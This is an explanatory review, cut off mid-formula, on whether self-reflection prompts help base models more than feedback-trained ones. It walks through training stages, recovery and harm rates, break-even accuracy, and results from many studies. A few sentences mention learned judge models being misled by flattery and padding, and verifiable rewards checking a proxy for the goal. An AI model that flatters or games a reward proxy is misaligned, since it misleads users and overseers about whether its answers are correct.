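# Do self-reflection prompts help base models more than models trained on human feedback?

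## Base models, human feedback and prompts to reflect

A self-reflection prompt asks or cues a language model to check its own answer and revise it if it finds a mistake. It can be as short as "Check your work." It is not obvious whether such prompts improve a model's reasoning, though they are easy to write and appealing because people often catch their own mistakes on a second reading. One hypothesis is that they help most in models with little or no training on human feedback, because models with plenty of it already check their work unprompted.

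Testing this idea requires a clear definition of "training on human feedback", because a modern assistant goes through several kinds of training and only one of them rewards answers because people prefer them.

### What each stage of training rewards

Developers usually build an assistant in four stages. The invented replies below illustrate them with a simple arithmetic problem. Tickets cost $7 each, the seller adds a single $2 booking fee per order, and a customer asks the price of four tickets. The right answer is $30. A tempting wrong answer is $36, from adding the fee to every ticket.

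Pretraining comes first and produces a base model. A network processes a very large body of text and, at each position, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The penalty at that position is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01, so training pushes the network towards likely continuations. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why* that a base model "does not answer you. It continues you." Given the ticket question, it might write "What do six tickets cost? What do ten tickets cost?", because on a worksheet one question tends to follow another. It might also write "$30" if the surrounding text looks like a page of worked solutions. Training favours correct answers only to the extent that correct sums are more common in the training text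 than incorrect ones.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Barolo (2026) explains in *From Tokens to Agents* that SFT applies the next-token penalty of pretraining to instructions paired with good responses. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, used roughly 13,000 demonstrations from human writers, whereas later developers often use millions of examples, many of them generated by other models. After SFT, the reply to the ticket question might be "Four tickets cost 4 × 7 = 28 dollars. With the $2 fee, the total is $30." Because SFT rewards resemblance to the demonstrations, a model can learn their form quite reliably and still give a wrong total, such as $36.

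Preference training replaces demonstrations with comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare several answers to one question, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the annotators' choices. If the reward model scores two answers at 2 and 1, the standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−(2−1)), gives a 73% chance that a person would prefer the first. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started this stage. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler method, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The ticket reply might now be "Happy to help! Your total is $30: $28 for the tickets plus a one-time $2 booking fee."

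At this stage, a response is scored on how much a reader is predicted to approve of it. A bare but correct "30" may well score below a confident, nicely laid-out but wrong "$36" if the annotators did not check the arithmetic, and Verma lists flattery and padding among the things that can mislead a learned judge model. Barolo notes that preference data can come from AI evaluators instead of people, so "human feedback" is a name for the method more than a description of who did the judging.

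In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model produces several complete attempts at a problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. For the ticket question, the reward is 1 for $30 and 0 for $36, regardless of tone. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, training can reinforce any working that tends to reach the correct one, including long working with false starts. For example, a reply might say, "4 × 9 = 36. Wait, the fee applies once per order, so 4 × 7 + 2 = 30." A model trained this way, or fine-tuned on the written reasoning of such models, is a reasoning model. Verma warns that the program may check a proxy for the goal instead of the goal itself.

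RLHF and RLVR are both reinforcement learning, but the difference between them matters for self-reflection. In RLHF, people may prefer answers that show no hesitation, and training would then discourage the model from stopping to doubt itself. RLVR rewards answers for being correct, whether or not the model hesitates, so training preserves self-doubt if it leads to more right answers.

Developers usually train in this order because, as Verma explains, reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce if every attempt scores zero. But some skip the middle stages. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models trained with SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, in that order, and also a branch called RL-Zero. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains that RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without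 SFT or DPO. An RL-Zero model may have learned to reason at length without any preference training.

### Two meanings of "base-tuned"

Researchers usually contrast base models with instruction-tuned ones, as *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) does. This contrast does not isolate the effect of human feedback, because instruction tuning often combines supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The term "base-tuned" sometimes refers to the less-trained models in the comparison, but it is not standard.

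"Base-tuned" could mean a model with pretraining only, or one that has also had SFT on demonstrations but no preference training. The two may respond quite differently when asked to check an answer. An SFT model has learned to respond to requests, while a base model, in Barolo's account, treats an instruction as text to complete. Given "Check your answer", the base model might check the answer, or it might write the next line of an imagined exam paper. The SFT model may also have learned to check answers from its demonstrations, particularly if a reasoning model wrote them. A finding about one kind of model therefore can't be assumed to hold for the other without a separate test.

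"Pretraining only" is also an imprecise category, because many developers now add a mid-training stage, a shorter run on selected material before they release the base model. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, point out that the mid-training of Olmo 3 included written reasoning traces. Before any reinforcement learning, that model can pause while solving a competition problem, write "Wait, is that correct?" and recheck a step. Older models are less likely to have been trained on such material. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* treats OpenAI's davinci-002 as a relatively clean example, and adds that nobody can rule out that more recent base models, such as Llama or Mistral, were trained on the output of other language models. A recent base model that reflects may be drawing on ordinary human text, or on the reasoning of a model that had already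 had RLVR.

### Three ways to prompt for reflection

Researchers use the word "reflection" for several procedures, and these make different demands on the model.

One kind of self-reflection prompt is an instruction given before the model answers, such as "Solve the problem. Before you give the final answer, check each step and correct any mistake." The model then writes a single response, which may not include a separate first answer to compare with the final one. A researcher therefore has to ask the same question twice, with and without the instruction.

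Another is a critique-and-revise turn after the model has answered. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a three-step version in which the model answers, is asked to "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and is then asked to improve the answer based on those problems. One round takes three calls to the model instead of one. The phrase "find problems" implies that there are some. A more neutral request from the same paper begins "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect." Either request might lead a model that wrongly answered $36 to notice the booking fee, but the "find problems" request seems more likely to make a model that correctly answered $30 report an error that doesn't exist.

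The third procedure uses a cue instead of an instruction. The researcher adds a word such as "Wait," to the end of the model's own text and lets the model continue. After "4 × 9 = 36, so the total is $36. Wait," a plausible continuation is a correction, because that is what tends to follow the word there. Essential AI (2025), in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, used this cue on partly trained base models, which don't need to understand instructions to continue a sentence. The cue can also be used with reasoning models. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) lets a model finish its answer, reopens its reasoning section with the word "Wait", allows either 100 or 1,000 further tokens, and then calls for a new answer. The paper acknowledges that the model may use the added space for further ordinary reasoning as well as for reflection. With every form of the prompt, a gain might come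 from checking or just from having more room to work.

All three procedures can be intrinsic self-correction, Huang and colleagues' term for revision that relies on the model alone. They distinguish it from revision with outside feedback, which can come from a person, another model, a tool such as a calculator, or the correct answer itself. In some earlier experiments, researchers used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so right answers were never changed and the model never had to judge whether its answer needed revision. Telling a model that its answer of $36 is wrong gives it a hint about the sum that asking it to check the answer does not.

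The wording of a reflection prompt can also give the model outside help. Huang and colleagues describe a writing task in which the model had to use all of 20 to 30 given concepts. The original first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them, but the feedback prompt did. An improvement could therefore come from the clearer instruction rather than from self-criticism. A fair test puts the full task into the first prompt, so that the reflection prompt adds only the request to reflect.

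### The hypothesis as a difference between two gains

The hypothesis concerns how much a prompt adds to each model, not which model is better at reasoning. For any one model,

gain = accuracy with the reflection prompt − accuracy without it.

The quantity of interest is then

D = gain of the base model − gain of the feedback-trained model,

and the hypothesis says that D is greater than zero. Suppose that a prompt raises a base model from 40% to 46% and a feedback-trained model from 70% to 72%. D is 6 − 2 = 4 percentage points, which fits the hypothesis although the feedback-trained model is far more accurate throughout. D can also be positive when the prompt helps nobody. If the base model stays at 40% and the feedback-trained model falls from 70% to 67%, D is 3 points, yet it would be odd to say that the prompt "helps" base models. The two gains have to be reported alongside D, and each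 of them depends on how many wrong answers the model repairs and how many right ones it spoils.

The comparison means most when both models descend from the same base and face the same questions with the same prompt. An SFT model from the same line is useful as a midpoint, because D splits exactly into two parts:

D = (gain of base − gain of SFT) + (gain of SFT − gain of feedback-trained).

The first part comes from learning from demonstrations and the second from preference training. A claim that uses "base-tuned" to mean an SFT model is about the second part alone. If a released assistant has also been trained with RLVR, that adds a third difference, and a positive D might not be due to human feedback at all.

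The case for a positive D depends on internalisation, in which training makes a model do unprompted what it previously needed a prompt to do. If preference training has made checking a habit, a request to check is redundant. Huang and colleagues have a related intuition that when a well-aligned model is given a well-designed first prompt, its first answer should already be the best available, and a further prompt may only lead the model away from it. Their argument requires a good first answer but not a habit of reflection.

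The rival prediction is that D is negative, because base models, unlike feedback-trained ones, often cannot follow the instruction. This objection applies most to the first two forms of prompt, which are requests. It applies much less to the cue "Wait," because base models already continue text. If base models gained little from an instruction but much from the cue, the likely obstacle would be following instructions rather than finding errors.

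The phrase "already reflect" also needs a definition, since a model might reconsider a step without writing anything that shows it. Essential AI distinguishes explicit reflection, where the output acknowledges and addresses a mistake, from implicit reflection, where the model reaches the right answer despite a mistake in the preceding text, without remarking on it. Counting every such recovery as implicit reflection, as Essential AI does, is generous because a model that ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem afresh would qualify. Counting phrases like "let me check" instead may credit a model with a habit that never changes its answers.

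## How a second pass raises or lowers accuracy

A second pass changes accuracy only when the model corrects a wrong answer or replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The gain from a self-reflection prompt is the number of answers corrected minus the number made wrong, divided by the number of questions.

Both numbers depend on where the model starts. Let a be its initial accuracy, r its recovery rate (the share of initially wrong answers that become right) and h its harm rate (the share of initially right answers that become wrong). Wrong answers make up a share 1 − a of the total, and the model repairs a fraction r of them. Right answers make up a share a, and it spoils a fraction h of them. So

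change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h.

For example, a model with a recovery rate of 30% and a harm rate of 10% that starts with 60 right answers out of 100 would correct 12 of the 40 wrong answers and spoil 6 of the 60 right ones, a gain of 6 points. If it started with 80 right answers, it would correct 6 and spoil 8 at the same rates, a loss of 2 points.

The break-even point is the initial accuracy at which repairs and losses cancel out. Setting (1 − a) × r equal to a × h and solving for a gives

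break-even accuracy = r / (r + h),

which is 75% in this example. Revision helps a model that starts below its break-even point and hurts one that starts above it.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* that accuracy under repeated revision also converges on this level, r / (r + h), from above or below, if the two rates stay constant and the model sees only its latest answer each time. They tested this on Llama3-8B-Instruct by choosing its first answers to set initial accuracy at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. Accuracy ended at the same value every time. The researchers sometimes had to cut a correct answer short to get a wrong one, so some of the initial errors were artificial.

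### Revision across 82 settings

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) measured these outcomes for 29 models with publicly available weights. The benchmarks were BoolQ (3,270 yes/no questions about a passage), GSM8K (1,319 school arithmetic problems) and Corr2Cause (2,246 questions on whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). Each model answered a question, then received the question and its first answer with an instruction to reconsider, and answered again. The results cover 82 of the 87 possible pairs of a model and a benchmark.

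Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. The formula roughly predicts the BoolQ result, because all but one of the models started above 77.8% there and so had many right answers that revision could make wrong. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, corrected 35.0% of its errors and made only 5.4% of its right answers wrong. At those rates, the break-even starting accuracy is about 86.5%. The model started at 89.3%, so it lost 1.1 points.

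Recovery and harm rates depend on the prompt as well as the model. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions on BoolQ while keeping their first answers fixed. One instruction was neutral, two pressed the model with increasing force to keep its answer, and two pressed it to switch. Average accuracy fell under all five, but least under the neutral one. Stronger pressure to switch added more harmful changes than helpful ones. Zhang reports no uncertainty intervals for these averages, so small differences between the wordings may not mean much.

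### How the worse reviser can gain more

The GSM8K results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, show why the size of a gain can mislead.

| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right, stayed right | 186 | 1,005 |
| Right, turned wrong | 44 | 44 |
| Wrong, turned right | 381 | 130 |
| Wrong, stayed wrong | 708 | 140 |
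| Initial accuracy | 17.4% | 79.5% |
| Recovery rate | 35.0% | 48.1% |
| Harm rate | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | +6.5 points |
| Break-even accuracy | about 65% | about 92% |

Llama's gain is about four times the DeepSeek model's, but Llama is worse at both correcting wrong answers and keeping right ones. Each model changed 44 right answers to wrong ones, which was about 19% of Llama's 230 initially right answers and about 4% of the DeepSeek model's 1,049.

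Applying Llama's rates at the DeepSeek model's initial accuracy gives

0.205 × 35.0 − 0.795 × 19.1 ≈ 7.2 − 15.2 = −8.0 points.

With the DeepSeek model's starting score, Llama's gain of 25.5 points would become a loss of about 8. The DeepSeek model's rates would produce a gain of about 39 points from Llama's starting score, so the DeepSeek model is the better reviser even though its actual gain was smaller.

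A base model will often start with lower accuracy than its feedback-trained descendant, so it can gain more from a second pass without being better at revising. This is a serious problem for the hypothesis. Suppose both models have a recovery rate (wrong answers corrected) of 30% and a harm rate (right answers made wrong) of 10%. A base model that starts at 40% accuracy gains 14 percentage points, and a feedback-trained model that starts at 70% gains 2. D, the base model's gain minus the feedback-trained model's gain, is 12 points, although the two revise equally well. If the base model were worse at revising, with a recovery rate of 20%, it would still gain 8 points, and D would be 6.

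The second pass gives the base model more right answers, which may help someone who only wants a better score. But this gain is not evidence that the feedback-trained model already reflects without being asked.

Newer commercial models show the same effect at both high and low starting accuracy. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested revision on SAT problems, which ask for true/false values that satisfy a logical formula. Gemini 3 Pro corrected every error but gained only 3 points, because it started at 97%. Mistral Large corrected about half of its errors and gained 30 points from a start of 35%. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Mistral Large changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones and still gained 3 points, because only 9.5% of its answers were right at first.

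When a model starts below chance, its gains on a second pass may come from guessing again rather than from reflection. If it discards its answer and picks at random from k options, its recovery rate is 1/k and its harm rate is 1 − 1/k. Its break-even accuracy is therefore 1/k, the score expected from guessing.

Drifting towards a common answer can have a similar effect. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), which introduced the Corr2Cause benchmark, reports that always giving the more common answer scores 84.77%. Two of Zhang's models score exactly that before and after revision. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B gains the most on this benchmark, rising from 56.1% to 83.7%, just below that score. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the model learned something from rereading the question or only moved towards the more common answer.

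### Unreadable answers and short token budgets

Llama's starting score of 17.4% is suspiciously low. Meta's report on the model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 84.5% on GSM8K with eight worked examples in the prompt. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) gives 79% to 82% for the same model. It also gives about 89% for Gemma-3-12B, which starts at 17.8% in Zhang's results. Even after revision, Llama reaches only 43.0%, about half its usual score. A gain of 25.5 points would be impossible from a start of 84.5%, because the score would exceed 100%.

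A tight limit on output length is one possible cause. Zhang used a limit of 256 tokens for Olmo-3-7B on GSM8K, though settings varied between models. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) found that small Qwen2.5 models needed an average of 285 to 300 tokens to write out one solution to a GSM8K problem. A limit of 256 would cut off many such solutions. The scoring program might then find no answer, or it might take a number from the unfinished working and mark it wrong. The second possibility matters because Olmo-3-7B scored only 40.4%, even though just 18 of its 1,319 first answers were unreadable.

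Reasoning models were allowed more tokens but also ran out. Phi-4-reasoning-plus reached its limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens on 650 of its first attempts. A second pass gives such a model another chance to finish, and finishing could look like correcting a mistake.

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated these effects by dividing the change in accuracy into three parts: changes where both answers were readable, gains where only the second was readable, and losses where only the first was. They did this for 29 combinations of model and task, using models with 0.8 to 12 billion parameters. In the 12 combinations where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, changes in readability generally affected accuracy more than changes between readable answers did.

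On a second pass, Qwen3.5-9B gained 14.5 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, but only 0.8 of those points came from questions where both its first and second answers were readable. When the researchers forced the model's existing reasoning to end in a valid option letter, the gain fell to 5.3 points. Most of the apparent improvement came from formatting, although the remaining gain could include some real correction.

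Prompt design could reverse the result. Under prompts that often led to cut-off answers, revision lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on GSM8K by 6.8 points. With clearer examples, a shorter revision instruction and more tokens, revision raised accuracy by 1 point. In an exploratory test on the unreadable first answers, Chen and colleagues added "Therefore, my final answer is" and let the model continue. This produced the right answer in 63.5% of cases, compared with 19.2% for two full rounds of revision. On two other benchmarks, however, full revision recovered more answers than this short continuation did.

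These problems probably affect base models more, because they have not been trained to put an answer where an instruction asks for it. If the reflection prompt repeats the required format, a base model may appear to recover answers it had already worked out, which inflates D.

Format problems can also hide a base model's gain. In some of Zhang's GSM8K runs, the model had to reply KEEP or CHANGE, and the scoring rule kept the old answer in doubtful cases. Olmo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after revision. It explicitly chose KEEP 869 times, and the rule kept its answer by default another 432 times. A base model that found a mistake but ignored the reply format could have a recorded gain of zero.

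### Extra computation

A second pass uses extra tokens, so the usual control is majority voting, in which the model solves the same problem several times independently and the most common result is used as the final answer.

Mirzaei compared several prompting methods with majority voting using the same number of tokens, on Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. One method was Self-Refine, with three rounds of critique and revision. No method reliably beat voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten of them the method did reliably worse. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Self-Refine scored 3.6 points below voting on GSM8K and 6.3 points below on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On both, it was as accurate as a single worked solution but used nearly five times as many tokens.

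Extra attempts also helped the weaker model more. On GSM8K, going from one sample to a vote over 16 raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 70.1% to 80.9%, but the 7-billion-parameter model only from 90.1% to 93.4%. These models differ in size, not training stage, so this comparison does not measure the effect of preference training. However, a positive D could arise in the same way, because a weaker model can gain more from extra computation even without a reflection prompt.

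### Harder errors in stronger models

Reporting recovery rates instead of gains solves only part of the problem, because models with different initial accuracy have different errors to correct. A stronger model has already solved the easier questions, so its remaining errors may be harder to fix. Its recovery rate can then be low even if it is good at checking its answers.

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that GPT-3.5-Turbo corrected a larger share of its errors than the more accurate DeepSeek-Chat on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. When asked to check its errors, GPT-3.5-Turbo, which started at 66% accuracy, corrected 26.8% of them, while DeepSeek-Chat, which started at 94%, corrected 16.7%. When the models classified their own errors, 62% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's were calculation slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's. The rest were mistakes in logic or in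 understanding the problem, which rereading the arithmetic would not fix.

The evidence is limited. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors and corrected 5, so the 95% interval for its recovery rate runs from 6% to 35% and contains the whole interval for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The pattern also isn't general, since Gemini 3 Pro corrected all of its few errors on SAT, where answers are easy to check. Li tested revision only on wrong answers, so the results don't show how often it would make correct answers wrong, or whether DeepSeek-Chat or GPT-3.5-Turbo would become more accurate overall.

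The calculation with Llama's rates is therefore only an approximation. If Llama started at 79.5%, its remaining errors would be different and probably harder, so its recovery rate might be below 35%. Its harm rate might also change, since it would have more secure right answers.

### A fair comparison between training stages

Zhang's study does not isolate the effect of training, as the paper acknowledges, because its models also differ in family and size. It has no category for models with only pretraining, and its panel consists of instruction-tuned, code, mathematics and reasoning models. One entry, Mixtral-8x22B-v0.1, has the name of a pretrained release, but the tables shorten the names of instruction-tuned models, so it is unclear which version was tested. Its accuracy changed by less than 2 points on every benchmark. The model with the largest gain on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,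 is feedback-trained; Meta used SFT and DPO, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

*Olmo 3* provides checkpoints from every stage of training, along with the training data, so researchers can compare models that share a base. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compares 13 of them at the 7-billion-parameter size. It measures how varied their outputs are and does not test self-correction, but its design would suit a study of reflection. It also runs the reasoning models with an empty reasoning section, which helps to separate what a model has learned from the format in which it answers.

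Each checkpoint needs the same questions, the same reflection request in several wordings, enough tokens to finish, and a format it can follow. A base model may need a few worked examples in the prompt to follow the format. Unreadable answers should be counted separately. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) recommends documenting the rules for extracting answers and using more than one grader, because the choice of grader can affect which model looks better.

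The comparison also needs a control without reflection, such as asking the question again with the same token budget but no request to check anything. If accuracy rises equally in both conditions, the gain comes from the additional attempt.

Researchers should then report recovery and harm rates for each checkpoint and compare the gains at a common initial accuracy a:

adjusted D = (1 − a) × (r of base − r of feedback-trained) − a × (h of base − h of feedback-trained).

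In the earlier example, the base model had a recovery rate of 20%, the feedback-trained model had 30%, and both had a harm rate of 10%. The base model gained more, with an unadjusted D of +6 points, only because it started with lower accuracy. At a common accuracy of 55%, halfway between their starting scores, the adjusted D is 0.45 × (20 − 30) = −4.5 points.

The models still have different errors to correct after this adjustment, so researchers can give every checkpoint the same set of right and wrong first answers, much as Yang and colleagues planted answers to control initial accuracy. But a model may treat someone else's mistake differently from its own, so a good study would test both planted answers and the model's own. It would also need questions hard enough for the strongest checkpoint to make several hundred errors, since a recovery rate based on 30 errors is too uncertain to compare.

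## What reflection prompts do for feedback-trained assistants

Most research on self-reflection prompts has used feedback-trained assistants, so it bears on only one of the two gains in D. Researchers disagree about that gain. Early papers reported large improvements, later ones found that accuracy often fell, and newer results depend heavily on the task and the prompt's wording.

### Early gains and outside help

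Two methods from 2023 made self-reflection popular. *Self-Refine* uses one model, three prompts and no further training. The first prompt produces an answer, the second produces feedback on it, and the third produces a new version based on the feedback. The last two steps repeat until the output meets a stopping condition. In one example, a user mentions an interest in table tennis. The model's feedback was that its reply contained no information about the game, and the next version is more engaging.

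In *Reflexion* (2023), a language model attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and the model writes a comment on what went wrong. The comment goes into a long-term memory, which the model reads before it tries again. This resembles reinforcement learning, except that the lessons are stored as text and the model itself does not change. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), which describes a reimplementation, notes that Reflexion beat an earlier agent method, ReAct, on complex tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household.

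The evaluator in such a method can supply information that the model lacks. Huang and colleagues point out that Reflexion's question-answering experiments used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop. RCI, another 2023 method, also did this. Its reported gains were about 7 points on the GSM8K arithmetic problems and 15 on a test of everyday knowledge.

Self-Refine did not depend on access to correct answers, but some of its gains came from an unclear first prompt. The clearest case is a writing task in which the text had to include 20 to 30 given concepts. When Huang and colleagues reran it on GPT-3.5 with the original prompts, revision raised the share of concepts included from 53.0% to 61.1%. A first prompt that explicitly asked for all the concepts reached 81.8% in one call. Revising those drafts lowered the share to 75.1% and took seven calls.

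### Revision without the correct answers

Huang and colleagues then tested four assistants on reasoning, with up to two rounds of critique and revision. They used GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge, with five options per question) and HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several articles). GPT-3.5 answered the full sets, and the other models answered samples of 200 questions, or 100 for HotpotQA. In one condition the researchers used the correct answers to determine when to stop revision, and in the other the model's own output determined whether its answer was kept.

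| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised, stopping when correct | Revised twice, no outside help |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |
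| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5% | not tested | 90.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | not tested | 83.0% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat, GSM8K | 62.0% | not tested | 36.5% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat, CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | not tested | 36.5% |

Stopping at the correct answer sets the harm rate to zero, so even guessing raises accuracy. GPT-3.5 initially got 24.2% of the CommonSenseQA questions wrong. If it had replaced each wrong answer with a random option it had not yet tried, two rounds would have corrected half of those errors and raised accuracy to 87.9%. Its actual accuracy was 89.7%, so random guessing by elimination could account for most of the gain.

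Without that help, accuracy was lower after two rounds in every row. The loss ranged from about 1 point for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K to 34 points for the same model on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often seem somewhat relevant, so a request to find problems can push the model towards one of them. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer in 74.7% of cases, and it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

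The evidence that reflection prompts lower scores is strong for Llama-2, which lost at least 20 points on both benchmarks under each of three wordings, but weak for GPT-4-Turbo. When asked to "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", GPT-4-Turbo finished half a point below its starting score on each benchmark, or one question out of 200.

Huang and colleagues compared majority voting with multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, one GPT-3.5 response per question scored 76.7%. Three copies that debated for two rounds produced nine responses and reached 83.0%, while a vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. Debate therefore seems to beat a single response because it gives the model more attempts. This is only indirect evidence about self-reflection, but Mirzaei's later test of Self-Refine itself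 also found no reliable advantage over voting.

Kamoi and colleagues' 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, is similarly critical. According to Stav and colleagues, it argues that the literature often overstates self-correction because of impractical set-ups or unfair evaluations.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

A model can fail to correct an answer because it does not notice the mistake or notices but cannot fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They built BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of step-by-step solutions that a language model wrote for five kinds of task, including multistep arithmetic, word sorting and keeping track of shuffled objects. Models were poor at finding logical mistakes in these solutions. When the researchers supplied the location of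 the mistake and had the model backtrack, results improved on all five tasks.

The model could therefore correct mistakes once it was given their location. But the location also reveals that a mistake exists, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often a model would change right answers to wrong ones if it had to judge for itself whether they were correct. Tyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier on data from other tasks, and it found mistakes better than a prompted large model did. This suggests that the solutions contained usable signs of error that the large model missed.

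*When Hindsight is Not 20/20* describes a small test that points to the same weakness. Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024) chose 20 questions that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly ten times out of ten and 20 that it had always answered correctly, then asked it to rate its understanding on a scale from −5 to 5. It usually gave itself 4 or 5 on both sets.

Reasoning models seem to be better at finding errors. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) tested several of them on BIG-Bench Mistake and concluded that they can identify errors, whereas conventional models perform poorly on all five tasks. If so, the skill may come from RLVR, or from the reasoning that RLVR-trained models write out, rather than from preference training. But the benchmark's solutions come from an older model, and a model that finds another model's mistakes may still miss its own.

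### Unreliable first answers and difficult questions

Li and colleagues also looked for conditions in which reflection helps. GPT-3.5 produced four independent answers to each question and criticised each one separately. It then read all the answers and critiques and gave a final answer. In a control run, it read the four answers without the critiques, which separates the effect of criticism from the effect of extra attempts.

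Critiques improved GPT-3.5's results on TruthfulQA but worsened them on HotpotQA. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and the researchers scored it by how closely an answer resembled preferred and undesired reference answers. On one similarity measure, GPT-3.5 scored 66.8 with a single answer, 60.7 with the control, which used additional answers without critiques, and 72.8 with critiques. The critiques more than made up for the drop caused by the additional answers. On HotpotQA, where people checked 1,000 answers by hand, accuracy was 80.3% with a single answer, 80.8% with the control and 76.2% with critiques. The additional answers made almost no difference here, so the loss came from the critiques. Llama-2-7b-chat showed the same pattern across the two benchmarks.

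The two scores do not measure quite the same thing. Criticism might make an answer to a TruthfulQA question more cautious, and so closer to the preferred reference, without improving the reasoning. The HotpotQA result also depends on the scoring method. Under automatic exact matching, which accepts only the reference wording, reflection appeared to lower the score by 13.5 points instead of about 4. Much of that apparent loss probably came from changes in phrasing.

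Li and colleagues then sorted the HotpotQA questions by human ratings of difficulty and by how often the model's first answers were right. To get enough wrong answers, they had the model answer from altered versions of the supporting facts. Reflection stopped helping once the share of right first answers passed about 20% on easy questions, 30% on medium ones and 50% on hard ones.

These turning points are break-even accuracies for groups of questions, and they rise with difficulty. Matching two models on initial accuracy is therefore not enough to compare training stages if one model gets its right answers on easier questions. The rise also casts some doubt on the idea that revision is less useful on harder questions, although many of the wrong answers in this experiment were artificial.

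### Neutral wording and temperature

Some researchers replied that the failures came from poor prompts. *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from CommonSenseQA. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that a snake in tall grass would be in a field. When asked to find problems with this answer, it switched to "tropical forest", on the grounds that snakes also live in forests. When simply asked to verify whether the response was the most appropriate answer, it kept "field".

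They tested three wordings on six benchmarks. One asked the model to find problems, as in some of Huang and colleagues' experiments. Another asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect, and a third, neutral wording used neither word. On average, the "find problems" wording lowered accuracy by 5.8 points for GPT-3.5, 8.6 for GPT-4-Turbo and 11.7 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neutral wording raised it by 1.1, 0.6 and 1.0 points respectively.

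So wording explains much of the harm. Zhang later compared five instructions and also found that neutral wording did the least damage. But there is little sign of a large hidden ability to correct reasoning. On CommonSenseQA, the neutral prompt raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.92% to 76.00%, or one question out of 1,221.

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues also suggest that RLHF might explain why some models are more sensitive to biased wording than others, but their results do not distinguish this from other explanations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had preference training through DPO, lost even more accuracy than the GPT models. The fourth model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, gained slightly under every wording, but it started with the lowest accuracy (55%), which makes a gain easier.

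Temperature is the other part of their reply. It controls how randomly a model chooses its next token, and at zero the model always takes the most probable one. Suppose that a model has to judge its answer "correct" or "incorrect", and that at temperature 1 it gives "correct" a probability of α. At temperature T the probability becomes

α^(1/T) / (α^(1/T) + (1 − α)^(1/T)).

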